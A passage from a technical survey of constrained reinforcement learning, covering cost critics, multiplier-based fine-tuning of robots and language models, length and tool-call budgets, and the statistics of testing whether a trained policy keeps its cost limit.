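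A cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, takes this vector as input. Its predictions steer the policy away from costly actions. Hogewind and colleagues found these predictions too biased to also set the multiplier. The bias prevented the robots from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. They attribute the bias to the amount of hidden information, the reuse of old data and the practice of training each prediction on the next one. They therefore updated the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode.

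The critic also predicts discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.995 per decision, while the limit applies to the undiscounted total. A cost of 0.05 at each of 500 decisions adds up to 25, but an accurate critic would predict only about 9.2 at the start.

Safe SLAC ended within the limit on every task except DoggoGoal1, where its average cost was slightly too high. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made that policy much safer but reduced its reward, so compliance depended on a setting that the designers adjusted after seeing the result.

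On one task, Hogewind and colleagues compared policies that read the latent state with ones that read a truncated history. Both ended within the safety-cost limit, and the latent-state policy earned more reward. Better memory need not lower safety cost, because training lets the agent incur cost up to the limit when that earns more reward. On another task, the robot had to push a box that blocked its camera. It stayed safe but made little progress, while simpler algorithms with direct sensor readings earned much more reward.

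### Cost critics that see the true state

When training in a simulator, designers can give the critic privileged information, such as the location of every hazard. The policy always acts on its own observations, so designers can remove the critic before deployment. Whether the privileged information biases the cost estimate depends on what else the critic receives.

In the earlier corridor example, people are inside 20% of the time and the sensor's readings are 80% accurate. The robot takes one reading at the door and then moves on to a fork, where it enters the corridor if the reading was clear and takes the detour if it was a warning.

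| Input to the critic at the fork | Expected cost after a clear reading | Expected cost after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.059 | 0 |
| True state only | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| True state and full history | 0.059 | 0 |

The last two rows average the critic's predictions over the hidden states that are possible after each reading. When people are inside, the robot enters only if the sensor misreads, which happens one time in five. A critic given only the state therefore learns a cost of 0.2 for "people inside", whatever the robot remembers. After a clear reading, its predicted cost for moving on to the fork is a fifth of the true cost. After a warning, it predicts a cost that the robot will avoid. These errors cancel over all episodes, giving the correct average of 0.04, so checking the average would not reveal them.

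A critic that receives both the state s and the history h avoids this bias. For any fixed policy, its correct predictions satisfy

V_c(h) = Σ_s b_h(s) V_c(h, s)

where b_h is the belief. Seeing the state therefore leaves the expected cost after each history unchanged, but spares the critic from having to infer the state. A critic that sees only a compressed history has a different weakness: if the memory merges histories, a policy update can make its predictions wrong.

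*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains two world models, which are recurrent networks that predict how a situation will develop and can generate practice episodes. One learns from camera images, and the other from privileged data such as hazard positions and the robot's velocity. The policy receives only the first model's memory, while the critics receive both models' memories. A further training step makes the first model's memory more similar to a memory that also encodes the privileged data.

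Huang and colleagues also prove that the best value for an agent that sees the state, averaged over the belief, is at least as high as the best value for an agent that does not see it. They conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. That conclusion does not follow for a critic that evaluates one fixed policy, because the equation above holds exactly. The theorem instead compares the optimal values of the two agents, and the deployed robot cannot follow the better-informed agent's policy.

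In the experiments, privileged information mainly increased reward. On three tasks with simulated walking robots, PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information. Average cost was 4.59 for PIGDreamer and 4.24 for SafeDreamer, both above the limit of 2, largely because a humanoid robot had a cost above 10 with either method. Privileged critics helped only marginally unless training also improved the policy's memory. Policies trained to copy a teacher with privileged information did worst, with a reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87. Such a teacher sees every hazard without having to look for it, so it cannot demonstrate how to act when unsure.

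It is unclear whether PIGDreamer met its cost limit on Safety Gym tasks. The paper reports average costs of 4.2, 0.93 and 0.43 for the same car-driving task in different comparisons and does not explain the differences. Each evaluation used ten episodes.

### Comparisons with memoryless policies

Huang and colleagues also compare PIGDreamer with methods that do not use history. Over four tasks, PIGDreamer earned an average reward of 14.5 at a cost of 6.0, constrained policy optimization earned 11.3 at a cost of 28.3, and a memoryless primal–dual method earned 5.2 at a cost of 26.6. But the memoryless methods were trained with a cost limit of 25, so most of the difference in cost reflects the limits. PIGDreamer also had a world model and privileged data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

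Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show why such comparisons must also report reward. They trained memoryless driving policies with a multiplier and a limit of 25 on average cost. In the hardest of three settings, 39.2% of episodes exceeded a cost of 25, and 31.6% exceeded 100. Adding a reward bonus based on an image-scoring model cut the share above 100 to 19.4%. However, the share of episodes with no cost and very little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. A policy with memory could also achieve a low cost by hardly driving.

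### Transformers that receive a cost target

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer on recorded episodes without further trial and error. As *CORMA* (2026) describes the design, the network reads the last K steps and two numbers, the reward and the cost still to come. During training, these numbers come from the rest of the recorded episode. At deployment, the operator sets them to a desired reward and a cost budget, and the software subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs, so the second number is the remaining budget. The same network can therefore be used with many cost limits without retraining.

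The network is not guaranteed to stay within the target, because it only imitates what earlier agents did in episodes with similar totals. Suppose the recordings come from a corridor robot with no sensor, which sometimes enters and sometimes takes the detour. Entering always earns a reward of 1, but in one episode out of five it also incurs a cost of 1. If the operator asks for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the matching recordings are exactly those in which the robot entered and incurred no cost. A network that imitated them perfectly would always enter, at an expected cost of 0.2.

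*CORMA* extends this approach to several constraints at once. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* adds a check at deployment. Its transformer generates several imagined trajectories, selects those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition and uses them as prompts for its own next actions. The reliability of this check depends on how accurate the imagined trajectories are.

### Robots that follow written instructions

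A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a model in simulated homes using Lagrange multipliers. The policy reads a window of recent observations and actions, and each safety violation adds 1 to the total that the constraint limits.

Some of these costs depend on the past. For example, a "blind spot" violation is a collision with an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Training assigns the cost of such an event to its last step. If the event began before the window, two identical windows can have different costs, so the window is not a Markov state.

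The table gives the success rate and average cumulative cost for three methods. FLaRe fine-tunes for task success alone, and FLaRe-RS adds safety to the reward.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.822 / 12.36 | 0.750 / 4.76 | 0.865 / 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 0.912 / 7.08 | 0.918 / 7.50 | 0.928 / 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 0.605 / 43.36 | 0.450 / 18.19 | 0.637 / 8.08 |

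SafeVLA reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 84% relative to FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. This supports using multipliers rather than safety terms in the reward, but the comparison does not test memory. The average cost on the longest task was still 8.08, and a large reduction from an unconstrained baseline does not show that a policy meets a particular limit.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal and doesn't enforce a boundary while the robot runs, so it proposes a separate safety layer. *ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training instead. Its critic estimates whether the robot can stay safe from a given situation, and the policy learns to pursue reward where it can and to recover near the boundary. Across five benchmarks, its safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. *SafeDojo* (2026)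 uses a video world model to predict future safety costs for training, which reduces the need for unsafe trials.

### New tasks without new weights

In safe in-context reinforcement learning, a transformer with fixed weights adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading its history of many earlier attempts. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, test this on a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurs a cost of 1. Other tasks involve wheeled robots without range sensors and simulated runners with an unknown speed limit.

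Their method, SCARED, limits the expected cost of every attempt, including the first. The agent receives its remaining budget as an input. A single multiplier penalises cost above the budget but does not reward cost below it, so a low-cost attempt cannot offset a high-cost one. In the two-action problem, the objective becomes p − λ[p − 0.3]₊, where p is the probability of the risky action and [x]₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. At λ = 2, this objective rises until p = 0.3 and then falls, so its only maximiser is the best permitted policy, which is not true of the ordinary Lagrangian for any λ.

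Moeini and colleagues prove that, assuming a zero duality gap, any policy this procedure converges to is optimal among policies that meet the limits, but they do not prove that the procedure converges. The implementation also penalizes individual attempts whose measured cost exceeds the budget, whereas the theorem uses expected cost.

SCARED was trained with goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map and tested with most of them near the edges. Reward rose and cost fell as the history grew, and nearly all attempts stayed within budget. Two methods that updated their weights on the new task, without reading earlier attempts, did not adapt safely. SCARED also performed worse with a shorter context, which is more direct evidence for the value of memory than any comparison between methods. Safe AD, a transformer trained to imitate another agent's learning records, did better with shorter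 contexts, so a long history helps only if training teaches the network to use it.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on each action. Several critics predict future cost from the history, and the shield uses the highest prediction to err towards caution. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, if an action's predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget by 2, the shield multiplies its probability by e⁻², or about 0.14, before rescaling, so the agent can still choose it. A theorem limits how much of the safety margin each step can lose through prediction errors, but the losses add up, so 0.1 per step becomes 7.5 over 75 steps. After a short history, the shielded agent earned more reward than a strong unshielded one on four of five benchmarks, at equal or lower average cost on all five. Most budget violations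 occurred when the budget was close to zero.

Average cost can hide violations when budgets differ between deployments, so *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) counts the attempts that exceed their budgets. It compares the Constrained Decision Transformer with Safe AD, which is trained on records from a more cautious teacher, and with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier to Safe AD. When an attempt exceeds its budget, A-Lag raises the multiplier and makes actions with high predicted cost less likely in the next attempt. The table covers four of the five test environments, all with unseen layouts or speed limits.

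| Test environment | Constrained Decision Transformer | Safe AD | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot seeking a goal | 19.5% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car seeking a goal | 27.0% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Two-legged runner | 23.9% | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Four-legged runner | 36.4% | 35.6% | 18.4% |

These rates show that the agents do not always keep to a budget. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments but earned less reward in four. With the four-legged runner, it exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess was the same. A-Lag's multiplier starts at zero, so it offers no protection during the first attempt at a new task. A-Lag also uses cost predictions for only the next step, so it cannot steer the agent away from an action that does no immediate harm but leads to danger later.

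## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Most methods for fine-tuning a language model under a cost limit use Lagrange multipliers, as methods for controllers do. Memory is less of a problem for language models, because the model usually reads the whole prefix. But a learned model often estimates the cost, and training updates the multiplier from small batches of responses. The standard guarantee also covers an average over all the policies that training produced, while operators deploy a single set of weights.

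### From human comparisons to a multiplier

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a constrained version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that later methods build on. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe its procedure:

1. Supervised training on example answers produces a reference model.
2. People compare pairs of responses for helpfulness. A reward model r learns to predict that they prefer response y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
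3. A cost model c learns from comparisons of harmfulness and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Positive scores mean unsafe and negative scores mean safe.
4. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and PPO updates it using r − λc and a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The multiplier λ rises if the average cost exceeds the limit d and falls if it is lower.

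For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and ρ̄A, where A is the advantage, ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and ρ̄ is that ratio clipped to a fixed range. As noted earlier, this clipping does not enforce a trust region.

Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset unsafe ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0, which meets a limit of 0. A model can also lower its average cost by making safe responses even safer, without giving fewer harmful ones.

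Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can make the cost model label safe responses as unsafe. In their example, both responses are safe, but one is slightly less so. The comparisons push their scores apart, while the labels push both below zero. If the safer response's score is fixed at −0.9, about two comparisons per label are enough to push the other score above zero. They call this flaw structural, but it depends on fixing the safer response's score. If training can change both scores, values of −20 and −10 fit all the comparisons and labels almost perfectly. A real cost model could still make this error, because it cannot set every score independently.

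Pandit and colleagues' comparison with human reviewers is stronger evidence. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model classed only 94 as safe. A cost model they trained on safe/unsafe labels alone classed 786 as safe, and reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged at least 628 harmless responses, including a refusal that contained the words "dangerous and unethical". Applying a multiplier to such a score penalises many harmless answers.

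### How normalisation changes the multiplier's weight

PPO needs a critic to predict future reward or cost from a prefix. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their scores. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where both statistics come from the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add cost limits and show that the division can distort the multiplier's effect.

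The obvious approach is to combine the scores first, as S = r − λc, and then standardise S. Let Z_r and Z_c be the separately standardised reward and cost, and let σ_r, σ_c and σ_S be the standard deviations of reward, cost and S in the group. The advantage is then

A = (σ_r/σ_S) Z_r − (λσ_c/σ_S) Z_c

The multiplier λ also affects σ_S, so raising it changes the weights on both reward and cost. Suppose four responses have rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and costs 1, 0, 1, 0. At λ = 3, the weights on Z_r and Z_c are 0.32 and 0.95. At λ = 10, they are 0.10 and 0.995. The increase in λ barely changes the weight on cost but cuts the weight on reward by more than two thirds.

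The effect is strongest when all responses in a group have the same reward. The reward then cancels out, and the advantage is −Z_c for any positive λ, so a multiplier of 0.001 penalizes cost as strongly as a multiplier of 10.

Girgis and colleagues observed similar behaviour on a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. When they combined the scores first, even a fixed weight of 0.01 on lava made the agent avoid it almost completely. With learned multipliers and a 1% limit on each violation, combining the scores first kept both violation rates near zero but made training less stable across runs.

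They solve this by standardising reward and cost separately before combining them, so λ directly sets the weight on Z_c. They also scale the weights on reward and costs to sum to 1. This makes the multiplier's effect more predictable, but in the original units the weight on cost relative to reward becomes λσ_r/σ_c. If half of a group's responses earn a reward of 1, this relative weight is 1.5λ when one response in eight is harmful and λ when half are.

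The multiplier update uses the measured cost, so it can correct for a distortion that is the same for every prompt but not for one that varies between prompts. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

Neither version learns anything about cost from a group in which every response has the same cost. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a harmful response.

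Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan short driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance for each of three rules. The table gives results on difficult real scenes. The overall score also counts progress and comfort.

| Training method | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
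| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO, scores combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, scores standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

Separate standardisation gave the best overall score, but the car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, against a target of 1%. In synthetic scenes that tested recovery from errors, it left the area in 17%. The test scenes were chosen to be difficult, which may partly explain why the car missed the target.

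Girgis and colleagues treated correctness as a constraint and short answers as the reward on grade-school mathematics problems. Separate standardisation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 88.7%. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1%, so GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed no critic.

### A budget for response length

Response length is a useful test case because software can measure it exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise the accuracy of mathematical answers while limiting the average length L to a budget of B tokens. The multiplier update is

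λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and Λ

where L̄ is the average length in the current batch. The natural cost for the policy update would be (L − B)/B, but this rewards shortening an answer even if it is already within budget. When Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with this cost, its answers temporarily fell below 10 tokens and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8%.

GRPO's normalisation probably contributed to the collapse. LACONIC combines reward and cost before standardising, so when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the shortest ones get the same advantage however small λ is. Liu and colleagues avoided the collapse by using max(L − B, 0)/B in the policy update, which treats all answers within the budget alike.

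This clipped cost can make the budget unenforceable. The method caps the multiplier λ at Λ = B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum length, so that a correct long answer always scores higher than a wrong short one. Suppose B is 2,000 and L_max is 4,000, so Λ is 1. Half the prompts are hard and need 3,500 tokens, while the easy ones need only 500 but can also be answered correctly in 1,500. With 500-token answers to the easy prompts, the average length would meet the budget exactly. But the clipped cost is zero at both lengths, so the model may use 1,500 tokens and average 2,500 overall. λ then rises to its cap and stays there, because even at λ = 1 a correct answer to a hard prompt scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, still higher than a wrong short one.

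The convergence theorem excludes this case by assuming the cap is high enough to enforce the budget. It also assumes exact averages, an exactly optimal policy at every step, and an average length that changes continuously with λ. Exact optimisation without a KL penalty tends to violate the last assumption, because the best response can change abruptly at a particular λ, as in the two-action problem. For answers scored right or wrong, the theorem limits the loss in accuracy to B/L_max. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the limit is 50 percentage points.

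The measured losses were much smaller. The table gives average length and accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Budget in training | LACONIC: tokens / accuracy | Ordinary GRPO: tokens / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 2,462 / 50.3% | 3,484 / 48.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,000 | 1,643 / 47.1% | 3,484 / 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,500 | 2,914 / 44.6% | 4,892 / 44.5% |
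| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 1,096 / 52.2% | 2,042 / 55.0% |

All four LACONIC averages exceed the training budget, one by 94%. The tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training, and used a different mix of problems. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on one benchmark and 3,976 on another. An average limit therefore applies only to prompts like those in training, even if cost is measured without error.

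An adaptive multiplier still worked better than a fixed one. With a budget of 1,000, LACONIC reached 47.1% accuracy with answers of 1,643 tokens. A fixed λ of 0.05 gave slightly shorter answers, at 1,528 tokens, but only 41.5% accuracy.

### Budgets for questions, tool calls and steps

In a conversation, the model must decide when to use its budget. Rajput and Vogelstein used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model that asks clarifying questions based on the conversation so far. They trained it at seven limits on the average number of questions. They standardised the reward and costs separately before combining them, and updated the multiplier before each policy update.

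The untrained model asked 0.86 questions per task and passed 69.0% of unit tests on average. Rajput and Vogelstein trained two models with a limit of 0.75 questions per task. One asked 0.72 and passed 74.8% of tests, and the other asked 0.78 and passed 76.1%. The second slightly exceeded its limit, but with 417 test tasks the difference could be due to chance. Each training batch had only 32 episodes. If the number of questions has a standard deviation of 0.5, a batch's average is typically off by about 0.09, so the multiplier's updates are noisy.

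Limits of 0 and 0.25 reduced accuracy below that of the untrained model. Limits above 1 barely affected training because the multiplier stayed near zero, but accuracy still improved, so ordinary training accounts for some of the gain. Models with binding limits asked more questions when the instructions had several defects, which they could do because the limit applies to an average.

A user may want to choose a different limit for each task. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told the agent its total and remaining budget in words at every turn. The policy's input is the task, the history, the total budget and the remaining budget, as in the method for every-episode limits but without discounting. They trained separate policies for budgets of tokens, tool calls and steps, using Qwen3.5 models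 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They compared training on ten budget-dependent rewards with training on task success alone.

A single constraint over all budgets would let the agent exceed small budgets and make up for it by staying under large ones. Two of the ten rewards therefore have a separate multiplier for each training budget, and each multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the corresponding budget too often. The underlying algorithm subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the distortion that this division causes in ordinary GRPO.

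One of these two rewards subtracts only the learned penalty, which is at most 1, the value of a successful task. Suppose the penalty is 1 and an agent has used up its budget but would have a 90% chance of success if it continued. Continuing gives an expected return of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, compared with 0 for stopping within the budget and failing. A simpler reward gives −1 to every episode that exceeds the budget, so continuing would return −1 instead of −0.1. This fixed penalty generally produced the best compliance. A penalty that grows smoothly with the excess most often produced the most successes within a given budget. The reward that combines a learned penalty with a penalty for the size of the excess, each at most 0.5, came closest on average to the best result at each budget.

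The best of these rewards improved both compliance and success within budget compared with training on success alone, including on budgets absent from training. However, software can enforce a token or step limit in every episode by stopping the agent when its budget runs out, so training only affects how much the agent achieves. A limit on harm is harder to enforce because operators cannot measure harm as reliably.

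### What a fixed penalty certifies

Pandit and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods guarantee the cost limit only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impossible. The first objection is right for standard primal–dual analyses, although some methods have guarantees for the final policy under stricter assumptions. The second does not apply, because the averaged policy is a random draw from the saved policies, not an average of their weights. Storing those policies is practical if fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights, as in the clarification experiments.

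Their alternative uses a fixed λ and penalises only the excess over the limit:

V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − d]₊

where [x]₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R and R and that λ is at least R/ε. It then states that a policy that maximises this objective has an expected cost of at most d + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

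In the proof, a violation above ε incurs a penalty greater than R, which makes the policy's score negative. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score equals its reward. The proof then assumes that this reward is at least 0, but the theorem's conditions do not require this.

In a small example, a safe response has reward −1 and cost 0, and a risky one has reward 1 and cost 1. With d = 0 and ε = 0.6, the theorem allows λ = 1.67. Always choosing the risky response then scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, while always choosing the safe one scores −1. The best policy under this objective therefore has a cost of 1, above the guaranteed limit of 0.6. Requiring λ ≥ 2R/ε fixes the theorem. With the KL penalty used in training, λ must be larger still, by an amount that depends on how far the best permitted policy is from the reference model.

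The fixed penalty can also enforce the limit exactly. In the earlier two-response example with a KL penalty and a limit of 0.2, the correct multiplier is 3.39. Any fixed λ above this value makes the best policy meet the limit exactly, while λ = 2 gives an expected cost of 0.5. The designer has to choose a large enough value without knowing the correct multiplier. Too large a value can hurt training. At λ = 30, all the responses that Pandit and colleagues tested scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

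Even the corrected theorem applies only to the global optimum, which PPO is not guaranteed to find. It also bounds only the average cost-model score, so it does not guarantee that any individual response is safe or bound the true rate of harm.

A related result covers choosing one response from N samples. If at least one sample scores within the limit, a large enough penalty ensures that the chosen response's score exceeds the limit by at most ε. This result needs the same correction when rewards are signed. An operator could do better without a multiplier by discarding all samples above the limit and choosing the most helpful of the rest.

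A cost model classified the fixed-penalty model's answers to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But the same cost model had supplied the training signal for the fixed-penalty model. People comparing answers to 1,172 prompts preferred the fixed-penalty model for harmlessness in 59% of cases, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the objective, so the results do not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

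### Limiting the share of regressions

A policy can satisfy a constraint on average and still have serious failures. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse. Their method uses supervised training, so the model learns from stored responses instead of ones it generates.

For each safety prompt x_i with a stored safe response y_i, they measure the degradation

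Δ_i = log π_ref(y_i | x_i) − log π(y_i | x_i)

At most a fraction α of examples may have a degradation above τ. In the experiments, α is 0.05 and τ is 0.1. A degradation of 0.1 means that the probability of the complete safe response falls by about 10%.

Counting examples above a threshold gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a function that is never smaller:

average of max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0) ≤ α

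With the paper's setting of β = 10, the expression inside the maximum is 10Δ_i, so the constraint limits the average of max(Δ_i, 0) to 0.005. Unlike a limit on the average of Δ_i, this does not let improvements on some examples offset degradation on others. It also ensures that at most 5% of examples have a degradation above 0.1, because a larger share would push the average above 0.005.

Let g be the left side of the constraint minus α. At each step, the method finds the direction closest to the ordinary fine-tuning direction that satisfies

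∇g · direction ≤ −κg

where κ sets how quickly the model may approach the limit. If the ordinary direction already complies, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it computes a multiplier for that step alone. The experiments set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, so the linear prediction of g after each step is at most 0. This resembles the linearised cost limit in constrained policy optimization.

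The starting model satisfies the constraint because its degradation relative to itself is zero. With exact gradients and continuous updates, every later model also satisfies it. But real training takes finite steps and estimates g from batches, which had ten examples each here. If 5% of examples were over the threshold, about 60% of such batches would contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to compensate for sampling noise, but the margin does not restore the exact guarantee.

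They tested the method by fine-tuning three models on data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows what share of the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts were harmful after training on a sentiment-classification task.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
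| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint prevented almost all of the added harm, but it only preserves the starting model's behaviour. A Llama model that gives harmful answers 78.6% of the time before fine-tuning can satisfy the constraint and remain just as harmful. The constraint also applies to the probability of stored safe responses, not to the responses the model generates for users. Fine-tuning with the constraint raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 17.0% to 26.7%, compared with 63.3% without the constraint.

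### A multiplier for each example

A single multiplier can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. In the two-response example, the multiplier λ ≈ 3.39 that met the limit of 0.2 on one prompt left the risky response with a probability of 69% on another. Lowering that probability to 20% would require λ = 2 + ln 36, or about 5.58.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier. In its safety task, the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless prompt, so a model that refuses everything violates the constraints.

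They note that strong duality fails for neural networks because the problem is not convex in the network's weights. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty. Written for one reward and one cost, it is

V_r − α[V_c − d + λ/(2α)]₊² + λ²/(4α)

where α > 0 sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The earlier problem of an agent that picks 0 or 1 twice without memory, which has a duality gap of 1/4, shows how this helps. With λ = 1/2 and α = 1, the augmented Lagrangian is highest at the best permitted policy and equals that policy's reward, so the gap disappears. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how large α must be, although Hounie and colleagues found that their results depended little on it.

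Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that are impossible to satisfy, so the method can relax the limit for example i by an amount u_i, with a penalty of βu_i². In the ordinary Lagrangian, the best relaxation is λ_i/(2β), so the limits are relaxed most for examples with large multipliers. The penalty limits both the number and the size of violations, whereas a chance constraint alone allows violations of any size within the tolerated share of examples.

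In tests on safety, tool use and ranking search results, individual constraints reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. But the multipliers exist only for training examples, so whether the model satisfies the constraint on a new prompt depends on how well it generalises.

### Which assumptions fine-tuning meets

The four standard guarantees each require something that an ordinary fine-tuning run lacks. Developers therefore rely on measurements of the trained model.

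| Guarantee | Assumption needed | Does transformer fine-tuning meet it? | What developers measure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero duality gap | Training can choose any distribution over responses, scores are bounded, and some policy stays under the limit with a margin | Not in general. The set of distributions that one network can produce is not convex | Reward and cost of models trained with different limits or multipliers |
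| Average-iterate feasibility | Policy updates have a proven error bound, cost estimates are accurate, and the operator draws from all saved policies | Rarely. Clipped updates on small batches have no such bound, and operators usually deploy one model | Average cost of the chosen model on test prompts |
| Per-update bound | The old policy's cost is known, and the total change in its response distribution has a small proven limit | No. Clipping does not limit the total change, and practical thresholds are too loose for a useful bound | KL divergence on sampled responses and average cost in each batch |
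| Every-iterate feasibility | The first policy meets the limit, and each update uses exact or conservatively bounded estimates of the constraint | Partly. The first policy complies if the limit is relative to its own behaviour, but ordinary batch estimates are neither exact nor conservative | Rate of harmful answers or violations after training, sometimes also at saved checkpoints |

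## Testing whether a trained policy keeps its limit

An operator can bound a trained policy's violation rate or expected cost by running it, even if no theorem covers its training. The test treats each complete episode as one random draw, so it requires neither a Markov state nor access to the network, and a policy with a long memory needs no more test episodes than a memoryless one. The episodes must be independent, and the bound applies only to the tested system and conditions.

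### Fixing the policy and its memory

The tested system includes everything that affects the actions: the network's weights, the rule for sampling actions, the length of the window, the starting value of the memory vector and, for a language model, the software that shortens old context. Changing any of these after the test creates a different policy. If the operator will deploy a mixture of saved policies, each test episode needs a new policy drawn from that mixture.

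The episodes used to test a policy must also be separate from those used to choose it. Suppose 20 saved checkpoints all slightly exceed the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten-episode evaluations to select one checkpoint from each training run, then tests it on 1,000 further episodes.

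### How many episodes a test needs

If a policy exceeds its budget with probability p, the probability of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. An operator who sees no violation in 3,000 episodes can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

If there are violations, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest violation rate compatible with the number observed, at the chosen confidence level. The middle column below comes from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose internals the buyer cannot inspect.

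| Violations observed | Episodes needed to show a rate below 5% (90% confidence) | Episodes needed to show a rate below 0.1% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 77 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 105 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 184 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 306 | 17,000 |

GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while early results look promising. This weakens the guarantee if the operator applies the ordinary bound at every check. A policy with a true violation rate of exactly 5% would have an 18% chance, not 10%, of passing at one of the first three rows of the middle column. The operator should either fix the number of episodes in advance or divide the permitted error among the checks.

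Bounding an expected cost takes more episodes. If every cost return lies between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V_c(π) ≤ average cost + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If each step's cost is at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an episode's discounted cost is at most b = 10, and a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 episodes. At γ = 0.99, b is 100 and the same margin takes 1.5 million episodes.

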